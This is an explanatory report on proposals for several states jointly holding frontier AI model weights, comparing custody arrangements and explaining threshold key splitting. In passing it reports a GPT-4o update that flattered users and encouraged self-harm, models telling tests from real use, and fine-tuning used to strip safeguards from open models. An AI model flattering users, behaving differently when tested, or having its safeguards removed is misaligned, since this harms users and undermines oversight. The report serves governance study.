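# Shared multilateral custody of the most capable AI models

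## What is shared custody of an AI model, and which two dangers is it meant to avoid?

Under shared multilateral custody of an AI model, several governments or organisations jointly hold the model, own it and decide who may use it, so that no party can copy, run, alter or release it alone. Advocates propose this for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, as a middle course between publishing a model for anyone to download and leaving it with the company or state that built it.

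### What the file is

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model’s outputs", and Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* adds that the weights contain much of what the model learned in training. Training is the long and expensive process of adjusting the weights until the outputs are good. Running the model means loading the weights onto chips and using them to compute an answer to a request, which leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning means training the model a little more on new examples. It changes the weights slightly but can change the model's behaviour a lot, at a tiny fraction of the original cost.

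Because the weights are a file, a copy is as good as the original, and the owner of the original may never learn that a copy exists. Whoever has the file and enough chips can run the model and fine-tune it without asking anybody. (The chips are a real condition. The largest models need a great deal of hardware and skilled staff.)

This is why having the file matters more than having legal title to it. In September 2026 the security firm OPAQUE published a technical standard for locking weights to approved hardware. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) explains that the standard is needed because the builder has no technical way to enforce a contract once the weights leave its own data centre. A court can order someone to delete a copy, but it first has to find the copy and have power over the holder. If the holder is a foreign government,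 the court will often be unable to find the copy and have no power over that government.

### When everyone has the file

An open-weight release puts a model's weights on the internet for anyone to download. People often call such models open source, though most developers keep back the training data and the training code. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes these releases as one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but nobody can undo the release.

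*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases that show the difference. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI also published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could only have released a corrected version and hoped that people would switch.

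Safeguards also tend to fail after a model's weights are released. Some are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a user who runs the model at home can leave them out. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the weights, which fine-tuning can undo. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They expect that enough fine-tuning will defeat any protection, so a developer can at best make removing it laborious. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals by accident too.

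A developer that tests a model before release could still miss a dangerous ability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to produce, found that reliable testing has become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. If the ability came to light after release, the developer could restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it could not recall one whose weights it had published.

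This danger is called proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to actors nobody can restrain. It can happen through open release, theft or imitation.

Still, the case for openness is strong. Researchers can examine an open model from the inside, hospitals can run it without sending patients' data abroad, and small language communities can adapt it themselves. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models, add that open weights spread power beyond a few rich countries and laboratories. They expect misuse of the very largest models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because of the hardware involved, and see no substantial evidence that open release makes people more likely to lose control of an AI system. The think tank CFG grants in *Beyond the binary* that widespread catastrophic misuse of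 open models had not happened when it wrote, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. The worry is mostly about models more capable than those already released, and the best open models trail the best closed ones by only six to twelve months, according to estimates cited by Casper and colleagues.

### When one party has the file

OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update because it alone held the model file. That is an obvious benefit of sole control, but critics worry about what else it allows.

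The most obvious of these is cutting off people's access. An editorial in India's Hindustan Times, *Two sides to China’s open AI proposal*, compares using a closed model to renting, on prices and terms that the laboratory sets, and using an open one to owning, with higher running costs. Users of a closed model can lose access through no fault of their own, as Anthropic's customers around the world did in June 2026 when the company disabled two models after a US export directive (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

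A sole holder can also use the model in ways nobody outside knows about. A developer usually runs a new model internally before releasing it to the public, and the tasks it does there are private. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure infrastructure for making outside authorities aware of internal deployments that cross regulatory thresholds as one of the things researchers still need to develop. This suggests that a regulator would have trouble finding out about such uses, though it is not evidence that any company is hiding something sinister.

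The gravest worry is that whoever holds a sufficiently powerful model could use it to seize power. Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives this as a main reason to prefer a multinational project to a purely American one, because more constraint on any single country lowers the risk of a dictatorship that rests on AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) A company could also seize power this way. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sketched three possible endgames in an internal briefing. In one, a single developer gets an AI that improves itself, gains overwhelming economic power and uses it to "melt everyone else’s GPUs", meaning destroy its rivals' chips. The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames,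 including one company dominating all rivals*, which relays the report, quotes him calling that outcome terrible.

How likely this is depends on whether one party gets far ahead of all the others, and the usual reply is that competition prevents it. OpenAI makes this argument in *People must remain in control of the future*, where it says it wants many companies to succeed and no sole winner. The argument also counts somewhat against shared custody. Forethought concedes that a joint international project could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies do, because it would put the most advanced work in one place. That failure is called capture, which means that one party, or a small group, gains effective control of a model that several were supposed to hold in common.

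Avoiding one danger tends to bring on the other. Publishing the weights ends everyone's dependence on a single holder, but the model can then no longer be withdrawn. Withdrawal remains possible if one holder keeps the weights, but everyone else then depends on that holder. Shared custody aims to keep the weights unpublished while dividing authority over them.

### Four powers that can come apart

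"Control of a model" bundles together at least four things.

- **Possession of the weights**: who physically has a usable copy of the file.
- **Ownership**: who has legal title, and with it a claim on the profits.
- **Permission to use**: who decides which people may run the model, for what, and how much.
- **Permission to change or release**: who may fine-tune it, replace it, or publish it.

Some proposals already separate these powers. In the plan that Forethought sketches, private companies may buy equity in the project but only countries get votes, so a company could own part of a model and have no say in what happens to it. Technical researchers tend to focus on the last two powers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) uses "shared model governance" to mean distributing control so that training or running a model requires every party's agreement.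 Under that definition, anyone could own the model. Unanimity is only one possible rule, and a looser one might require two of three parties to agree.

An invented case shows why the distinctions matter. Three states, Arden, Brisa and Corran, each pay a third of the cost of training one model, which runs on computers in Arden. Below are three treaties they might sign, and who would hold each power in practice under them.

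| Power | Treaty 1: joint company | Treaty 2: joint lock | Treaty 3: joint lock and joint board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession of the weights | Arden | Any two states together | Any two states together |
| Ownership | Equal thirds | Equal thirds | Equal thirds |
| Permission to use | Joint vote on paper, Arden in practice | Arden | Joint board |
| Permission to change or release | Joint vote on paper, Arden in practice | Any two states together | Release: any two states. Changes: Arden |

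Under the first treaty, the three states are equal shareholders, and a readable copy of the model file sits on servers in Arden. If Arden's government fine-tuned the model for its army, the other two states would have a strong legal case, but they might not find out about the fine-tuning.

The second treaty encrypts the file and splits the key so that any two states can unlock it but no state can alone (cryptographers call this a threshold scheme). Arden can no longer publish the weights by itself, but it also can't stop Brisa and Corran from publishing them over its objection, a risk a host might not have expected. The treaty also doesn't prevent Arden from denying the other states access. If the three unlock the model once to start the service and an Arden agency then hands out the accounts, Brisa's hospitals could lose access the following week.

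In the third treaty, a joint board also controls the accounts, but the treaty appoints Arden's national laboratory to prepare improved versions. Arden therefore decides what the model becomes, and Brisa and Corran share custody of whatever it hands back. All three treaties could accurately be called "joint ownership agreements", so it helps to ask who would hold each of the four powers under any proposal, both in normal times and after a quarrel.

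### What shared custody is not

Much of what governments discussed in 2026 sounds similar and leaves all four powers where they were.

An inspection body checks projects that others own and run. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) likewise proposes constraints on developers that outsiders can verify and audit. One endgame in Altman's briefing copies the International Atomic Energy Agency, with audits and independent checks on every laboratory. In another, the laboratories merge their work, or channel it, into a single international consortium that supplies models to the participating nations. Only this second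 design comes near shared custody, because inspectors can report that a developer has broken the rules but hold no key they could withhold.

A standards body is a step further from shared custody, since it sets common tests and leaves each developer to build what it likes within them. The Paris declaration of November 2026 is an example, signed by Canada, France and several other governments along with AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to some independent testing, early warnings and shutting systems down when things go wrong; neither the US nor the Chinese government had signed. The text is non-binding, and Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes a plan for a public repository that would present risk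 assessments in one format. Some proposals go as far as sharing equipment. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, whose argument PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises, want mid-sized countries to pool testing facilities and make access to their markets conditional on safety requirements. The countries would jointly hold the testing laboratory but have no share in the model.

A company's access programme can look the most like shared custody, because it may use the same technology. OPAQUE's standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, keeps a model's weights encrypted until the customer's hardware proves that it meets conditions the builder has approved. The builder can withdraw access if those conditions change. Because one party controls both the conditions and the access, the customer has a more secure form of rental rather than shared custody.

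Building a model together does not amount to shared custody either. At a BRICS+ summit, President Xi Jinping of China proposed pooled computing power and shared foundation models for the member states, and he wanted the results to be open source. The member states could not keep custody of such a model, because anyone could download it.

As of early December 2026, nobody is publicly known to hold a frontier model in shared custody. The declaration that the United States and nine partners signed in San Francisco in November is about securing the supply chains behind AI, including energy, logistics and digital platforms (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). When Reuel and colleagues surveyed the technical groundwork, they found relatively little work on splitting a model between parties for shared custody, and they called enforcing joint control through protected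 areas of a chip hypothetical.

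## Who has proposed it, and what would each proposal set up?

Since 2023, researchers and think tanks have published a handful of plans for a frontier model that more than one country would own or govern. The plans differ most on membership. Some would center the project on the United States, where most of the chips and leading laboratories are. Others would create a single project for the whole world, and others would have mid-sized countries go ahead without the United States or China.

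### Two plans led by the United States

The most concrete plan is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill wrote for Forethought in January 2026. He named it after the consortium that several states formed to run communications satellites.

Nine countries would found the organisation. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are included because they already share sensitive intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because the supply chain for advanced chips depends on them. Taiwan also matters to that supply chain, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group because he thinks this would make China more likely to join. He leaves China out because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it. Both could become ordinary members later, as could any government that buys a stake and accepts the rules.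 The draft treaty in his appendix extends the invitation to companies worth more than $1 trillion.

The organisation would own the models, and its members would own shares in it. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders would share 15%, and countries that keep the rules without joining would hold 10%. Later members and private investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages, to pay for successive training runs. Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, so the United States could decide ordinary matters alone.

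The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, instead of building a new laboratory. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill wants the project to be so far ahead of any rival that it can slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken. He accepts that the extra money would bring AGI sooner.

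Two provisions make this more than a joint company, and MacAskill proposes both because he fears the United States might take full control of the data centres once they had produced an AGI. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agreed.

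The six-of-nine rule would let six founders unlock the weights without the United States. The voting rules would forbid them to publish the model, but no technical barrier would stop them. If each government can use the switches alone, one government in a quarrel, or someone who had hacked it, could halt the project for everybody.

Members would receive influence over decisions, the right to buy frontier chips and profits in proportion to their investment. A non-member country could be "in good standing" if it had verifiably trained no very large model without permission and had not attacked a member. It would get a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. It could also buy cheap but restricted access through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on someone else's servers. Countries that refused these terms would lose all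 AI-related trade with the project's members.

MacAskill describes the note as work in progress on research he does not plan to pursue. He is sure that many of the specifics are wrong, and he endorses even the general idea only tentatively. He worries about the concentration of power, the lack of precedent for governing a technology this way, and the risk that governments acting together might decide slowly or badly. He calls his choice of founders unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any meaningful international say over AGI.

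He includes split weights only "if technically feasible", and the draft treaty has no clause on them or on the switches. Training changes the weights continually, so the hired company's machines need them in usable form. Whoever controls those machines has something close to possession of the weights until training ends. If governments signed the treaty as drafted, they would get something like the joint company of Arden, Brisa and Corran, with the computers spread over more countries.

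*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, published online in July 2025) sets out a plan that would give Washington still more control. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and Western companies such as Nvidia, ASML and OpenAI. He compares it to the US-led programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which allies who paid more got more of the technology, better chances to bid for contracts and earlier deliveries. He notes that the programme is also notorious for running late and over budget.

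In the AI version, the allies would contribute money, chips, energy and researchers. The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Belfield expects the US government to notify and consult the allies but make the decisions itself, because it would not risk deadlock or losing a vote. A partner that disliked a decision could object or leave. He leaves the structure and funding, and presumably legal title to the models, to an agreement among the participating states.

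Belfield describes two ways for the partners to use a model once the project has trained it.

- **Central access.** The project keeps the weights, and people in the participating countries send requests to it through an API.
- **Licensed copies.** The project sends the weights, securely, to a licensed company or public agency in each participating country. That body can fine-tune the model for local purposes and run its own API.

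He likens the second route to a uranium enrichment plant that ships low-enriched fuel to power stations in many countries. Inspectors check that the power stations don't divert fuel, and an international agency would watch the licensed bodies for copying and for fine-tuning that gave the model dangerous abilities. An ally with a licensed copy would be much more independent, since it could keep running the model after a quarrel. Licensed copies would also give thieves more places to steal the model from. Neither route requires several parties to agree before anyone can use the weights.

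Belfield does describe a joint lock of that kind, but he puts it on chips. Under a separate agreement on chip exports, chips could carry a feature that lets a frontier training run start only after every party has approved it cryptographically, which he calls akin to distributing a veto. The lock would control the training of new models but would not change where existing weights are held.

Belfield ranks his partnership against a purely private project and a purely national one on seven properties. The partnership comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement, offered as a contribution to a debate. The first place on misuse is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan, because he argues that a project with several decision-makers is harder to abuse, yet he expects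 one government to decide. Any restraint on that government would have to come from the allies' power to take their money and chipmaking machinery elsewhere.

The partnership would start with a pilot and order the next generation of chips for it in advance. If the pilot went well, the partnership would build larger clusters and then absorb the remaining private and national projects. Belfield would not ban those projects, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps to nobody else for a time. The partnership would exclude China throughout because Belfield considers the risk of espionage unacceptable, though it might reassure China with inspections and shared information.

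### One project for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the oldest and strictest of these plans in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. A single secure facility, in a neutral place such as Singapore, would have a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stop training models above a fixed amount of computing, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI had already released. MacAskill's draft treaty sets its limit a thousand times higher, which gives some idea of how far the frontier moved in between.

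Cloud companies would block any larger job, and member states would track AI chips and refuse to export them to countries outside the treaty. Inside the facility, the sensitive computers would be disconnected from the internet, and scientists would see only their own part of the work. Research would begin with models at about GPT-4's level, and the staff would try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

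Member states would share the benefits, first scientific discoveries such as medical treatments and later the profits from more general systems, but they would not automatically see the research. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that including everybody conflicts with keeping secrets, so they want as many countries as possible in the ban and few people in the laboratory. The facility would hold the weights. They set out no voting rule, so it is unclear who could order a change to the model or a release. They also deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to the ban.

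They also consider a looser version, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, and cite two pieces from mid-2023 by Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report. Several laboratories under joint governance could try different approaches to safety, and someone who captured one would not control the whole effort. But this arrangement is harder to secure. If every laboratory holds the same model, a thief needs to get into only one of them, and if each trains its own, the governing body has several dangerous models to watch.

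Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, favours a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he describes a small but growing coalition of companies and countries that would pool their work in one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites. The coalition would first make its chips and data centres secure enough to resist the most capable attackers, then agree on how to build very capable AI safely, and only then build it. If it pooled its know-how before securing it, thieves would probably steal it.

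His standard for the security step is that the world should be highly confident that nobody can remove the weights from the data centres without a visible series of decisions involving many people, which is close to a definition of shared custody. His definition of the project doesn't specify which countries those people would come from, how they would decide, or who would profit. He also says he isn't sure this is the right plan, and he blames the lack of public support partly on the lack of a detailed plan.

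Everybody else would receive distilled versions, smaller models that the project trains on the large one's outputs. This division is sensible because the coalition would keep the most dangerous model. But the project couldn't recall the smaller models if it handed out their weights, so the coalition would need to be right about how weak they were.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has used the same label in interviews. He describes an international research collaboration on the last steps towards AGI, alongside an inspection agency and a body of many countries. He outlines these three institutions more than he specifies who would hold the model.

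### Projects without the superpowers

The remaining proposals start from the position of countries that expect to be left out. Bridge powers are mid-sized economies outside the United States and China that have substantial AI talent, data and computers but could not stay at the frontier alone. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue that relying on American or Chinese models exposes these countries to the usual risks of renting a closed model and lets the supplier copy their data, while holding back leaves them behind in productivity, science and military power. Bengio is one of the 29 authors, and the Blueprint's structure, with a few core facilities and computing spread among the members, resembles the network he suggested earlier.

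The argument for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people use it, so ten countries that share one training run each pay a fraction of the price. Running costs grow with the number of users, and each country can pay for its own use. Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff, and could receive rights to the model in proportion. Appointed leaders would run the project day to day, and the member states would oversee them.

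Abecassis and colleagues are much less definite about how the model would be shared. In a note, they list licensing it to members, running it centrally for them, releasing it openly, or some mixture. They assume licensing for illustration but leave the choice to the founders, whom they don't name.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes a more detailed European version. The institution's first members would be the EU and European Economic Area countries, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. It would be an EU joint undertaking, the legal form the EU already uses for its shared supercomputers. A board with one political representative from each member country would take the strategic decisions, including any significant release of a model, and a director would run everything else.

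The institution would restrict access to its models as they became more dangerous. It would publish the weights of its early models. When a model was too risky to publish, it would license the weights to qualified companies, which would pay for them and build products on them. When licensing was also too risky, it would keep the weights and run the model itself. Full members would vote and could use the most sensitive models. Partial members would get only less sensitive work, such as products that run in the cloud. The institution could also exclude companies with worrying ties to governments it did not trust.

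This is a reasonable answer to the objection that custody would lock up harmless models along with dangerous ones. But it depends on the board noticing in time that a model has crossed a threshold, and a mistake at the first stage cannot be undone. In the middle stage, several companies would each have a complete copy, as in Belfield's second route.

Project Tapestry is the only one of these projects that has started work. The AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it in April 2026 with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, as chief science adviser. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, LeCun argues that infrastructure tends to become open over time and that no laboratory can or should train the world's foundation models alone. India has committed to anchor the project through the company BharatGen.

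Participants train one model together without pooling their data. Each site trains a copy on its own data for a while, then sends its updated weights to be merged with the others', and all sites continue from the merged version. According to the project's own page, the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), every partner may then build a derivative of the shared base model that it fully owns and controls.

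The first results came on 1 September 2026, from four sites in India, Australia and the United States. When the sites merged their weights half as often for the same total amount of training, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing power and a better network than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and took in only a couple of updates from its partner. The experiment was small, but it suggests that in any consortium of unequal states, the best-equipped member may gain little from the others. The project also reported that further training on culturally grounded data changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use.

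The plan was to train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026. The frontier-scale effort would begin in summer 2027 at the earliest, and only if the project had secured enough computing power, data and money.

Tapestry's partners share ownership of the model without joint custody. Each site has a working copy, and the project describes the base model as open, so no partner could stop another from altering it. This frees the partners from dependence on a single holder, as they want. If the project ever produced a frontier model, it would face the same problem as any open-weight release.

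### Can bridge powers reach the frontier?

The Blueprint's proposal depends on the cost of frontier AI. Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of the leading training run and the leading computing cluster for each year to 2028.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

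The cost projections start from two systems built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Training Grok 4 cost about $480 million, excluding staff, and the hardware behind Grok 3 cost about $3 billion. The projections extend these costs at historical growth rates of 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times a year for clusters. Epoch AI, the research group that supplied much of the data, warns that the method has significant limitations. Each figure covers one run or one cluster, and a leading laboratory may pay for several in a year.

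They also cite much higher forecasts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected training runs of $5–10 billion by 2026, compared with their forecast of $1.1 billion. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028, compared with their forecast of $20.6 billion.

They project that Europe can afford to compete. They count more than €20 billion of EU commitments to computing, which would pay for a leading cluster in 2027 with money left over. But Europe has far fewer computers installed than the United States. In October 2025, the clusters that Epoch AI tracks had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. The EU planned to build five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Together they would have roughly half as many chips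 as the American total for 2025, though the United States would have kept building in the meantime.

In the Blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues compare their plan with the $300 billion or more that US companies expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon alone planned to spend about $725 billion that year, up from $410 billion the year before. The €20 billion of EU commitments is about 3% of that $725 billion. Petropoulos and colleagues ask for €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Each year's share of their total would be about 2% of the $725 billion.

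The comparison is somewhat unfair to the bridge powers, because the American companies spend a good part of that money on serving customers, and a joint project would need to match only what they spend on training and research. The advocates also point to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that came close to the leading models with far less money. But Abecassis and colleagues themselves describe DeepSeek's performance as comparable to the frontier though below it, and they argue for a joint project because trailing the leaders isn't good enough.

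Sceptics have other grounds for doubt besides money, and some of them come from the advocates' own pages.

- **Chips.** The project would run on American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes. A partnership that is meant to end dependence on the United States would therefore need American permission to grow. Under Belfield's plan, it would be at the back of the queue.
- **Defence.** Belfield considers a joint project by American allies without the United States. It could draw on Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He thinks the threat of it might give the allies some leverage. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for protection against China, and he doubts that they could defend themselves or that Britain or France would replace the American guarantee.
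- **People.** The Blueprint counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties to countries other than the United States and China. That includes anyone who was born elsewhere and now works in California, so it measures how many people the project could try to attract. Petropoulos and colleagues note that the EU's AI Office has already had trouble hiring. Abecassis and colleagues add that Meta seems to have struggled to reach the frontier, despite abundant computing power, partly for lack of leading researchers.
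- **Staying power.** AI chips last about four years, and Petropoulos and colleagues say that their initial funding could not sustain the institution indefinitely. A frontier model is out of date within months, so the governments would have to keep paying.

Abecassis and colleagues also argue that these countries should not simply use open models, even though they cost almost nothing. Some licences restrict military or commercial use, they write, and security agencies will probably stop companies from publishing the most capable models. The second reason is the better one, because countries that had relied on open models would be stuck with old ones if governments restricted new releases.

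It seems plausible that a determined group of bridge powers could build one model close to the frontier, but the money they have committed so far is unlikely to keep them there. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the project would still be worthwhile because it would strengthen members' economies and negotiating positions. That may be right, but it is an argument for independence rather than shared custody. If the bridge powers' model trailed the leaders, a few American and Chinese companies would still control the most capable models.

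### Who would hold what

The table compares the seven plans that come with some institutional detail on the four powers of custody.

| Proposal | Possession of the weights | Ownership | Permission to use | Permission to change or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | In encrypted parts with nine founders, six to unlock, if feasible | The organisation, with 52% of shares for the US | Members, with restricted access for countries in good standing | Two-thirds majority, which needs the US |
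| Allied partnership (Belfield) | The project in the US, and possibly licensed bodies abroad | Left to negotiation | Users in participating countries | The US government, though licensed bodies could fine-tune |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | The single facility | Not stated; signatories share the benefits | Vetted staff, with results for signatories | No rule given |
| CERN for AI (Brundage) | The joint project, with removal only by a visible decision of many people | Open in his definition | Coalition, with distilled versions for the world | Open in his definition |
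| Blueprint (Abecassis and colleagues) | Left to the founders | Left to the founders | Members, probably under licence | Left to the founders |
| Building CERN for AI (Petropoulos and colleagues) | Anyone, then licensed companies, then only the institution, as risk rises | The institution, which sells licences | Anyone at first, then customers and members | The board for releases, though licensed companies could fine-tune |
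| Project Tapestry (AI Alliance) | Every participating site | Shared base model; each partner owns its derivatives | Partners, and others if the base model is open | Each partner for its own derivatives |

Only MacAskill's plan would divide the weights among the members, provided the technology works. Brundage sets a standard that any lock would have to meet. The others place a complete copy with one institution, hand out several copies, or leave the matter to governments that have yet to join. Most cover membership, money and voting in far more detail than custody of the weights. A government that signed up to one of them would know what it had to pay, but in most cases it would still have to negotiate whether it could stop its partners from using the model without it.

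## How can the key to a model be split among several parties?

MacAskill's plan for Forethought calls for a lock that opens only when six of nine founding states agree. The mathematics behind such a lock dates from 1979 and is simple enough to do by hand. The harder parts are creating the key, looking after its pieces, and controlling what happens after somebody unlocks the file.

### Lock the file, then split the key

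A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes if each weight needs two bytes. The consortium encrypts this file by scrambling it with a secret random number called a key, which is usually 32 bytes long. The scrambled file is useless without the key, so the members can store copies of the file anywhere and only have to divide the 32 bytes.

The members could split the model file itself with the same mathematics, but each piece would be as large as the file. Under a six-of-nine rule, they would have to bring together six two-terabyte pieces every time they needed the model. Encrypting the key with another key doesn't help, because someone then has to guard the second key.

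If every member has a copy of the key, any member can unlock the model alone. If the members cut the key into nine pieces, losing one piece locks everybody out permanently. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with eleven scientists who want a padlocked cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five there must be a lock that none of them can open, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. The nine founders, with their rule of six, would need 126 locks and 56 keys each. Shamir's threshold scheme replaces the locks and keys with one number per member.

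### Shamir's scheme, worked by hand

Two points fix a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. So if the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each member gets one point on the line, any two members can find the secret together. For a threshold of three, the line becomes a parabola. In general, any k of n members can recover the secret D if it is the constant term of a polynomial of degree k − 1:

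$$q(x) = D + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \dots + a_{k-1}x^{k-1} \pmod p$$

Here p is a prime number larger than both D and n, and the other coefficients are random numbers from 0 to p − 1. "Mod p" means that only the remainder after division by p counts, so 13 mod 11 is 2. Member number i receives the share q(i). When k members meet, they multiply each share by a factor that depends only on who is present, and add up the results:

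$$D = \sum_i q(i)\prod_{j \neq i}\frac{j}{j-i} \pmod p$$

Suppose Arden, Brisa and Corran, the three invented states, want any two of them to be able to unlock their model. The secret is 7, the prime is 11, and the random coefficient is 3, so the line is 7 + 3x.

| Member | x | 7 + 3x | Share (mod 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Brisa | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Corran | 3 | 16 | 5 |

If Arden and Brisa meet, the formula gives them the factors 2 and −1. They compute 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, and 18 mod 11 is 7. Brisa and Corran have the factors 3 and −2, so they compute 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4, which is also 7 mod 11.

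Without another share, Arden knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 10. If the secret were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so Arden knows no more about the secret than an outsider does, and a faster computer wouldn't help. The slope has to be allowed to be 0, because otherwise Arden could rule out 10 as the secret. With a real 32-byte key there are about 10⁷⁷ possibilities instead of eleven.

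Shamir also points out that some members can hold more shares than others. In MacAskill's plan, this could stop the other founders from unlocking the weights without the United States. If the United States held four shares, the other eight founders held one each, and the threshold were nine, the United States could unlock the weights with any five of the others, while the eight without it would be one share short.

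### Creating, using and replacing the shares

In the basic version, described in the online note *Shamir Secret Sharing*, a "dealer" chooses the secret key and hands out the shares, so the dealer knows the whole key. If Arden's national laboratory were the dealer, Brisa and Corran would have to trust that it had deleted its copy.

Distributed key generation removes the need for a dealer. Each state secretly picks a random line, computes the line's value for each member, and privately sends the other members their values. Each member then adds the values it received to the one it kept.

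| | For Arden | For Brisa | For Corran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden's line, 4 + x | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Brisa's line, 9 + 5x | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Corran's line, 5 + 8x | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Sum (mod 11) | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The sums are the same shares as before, because the three lines add up to 18 + 14x, which is 7 + 3x mod 11. The secret is 7, but no state has seen it. In practical versions, each state also publishes a commitment to its line so that the others can catch a member that sends inconsistent numbers.

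Someone has to encrypt the weights, even though nobody knows the key that decrypts them. The usual solution is a pair of keys. The members jointly compute a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data, and hold shares of the private key, which is needed to decrypt it. The developer encrypts the weights with an ordinary 32-byte file key, encrypts that file key with the public key, and deletes the unencrypted file key.

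To open the file, the members use threshold decryption. Each member applies its share to the locked file key and sends in only the result. In one common method, unlocking the file key involves raising a certain number c to the power of the private key, here 7. Arden sends c¹⁰ and Brisa sends c². Combining these with the same factors as before, 2 and −1, gives (c¹⁰)² ÷ c² = c¹⁸, which equals c⁷ because exponents in this arithmetic also wrap round at 11. The private key is never reassembled, so the members can approve one version of the model without approving the next. By contrast, the machine in Shamir's original example, which signs company cheques when three executives insert their cards, briefly rebuilds the whole key and then destroys it.

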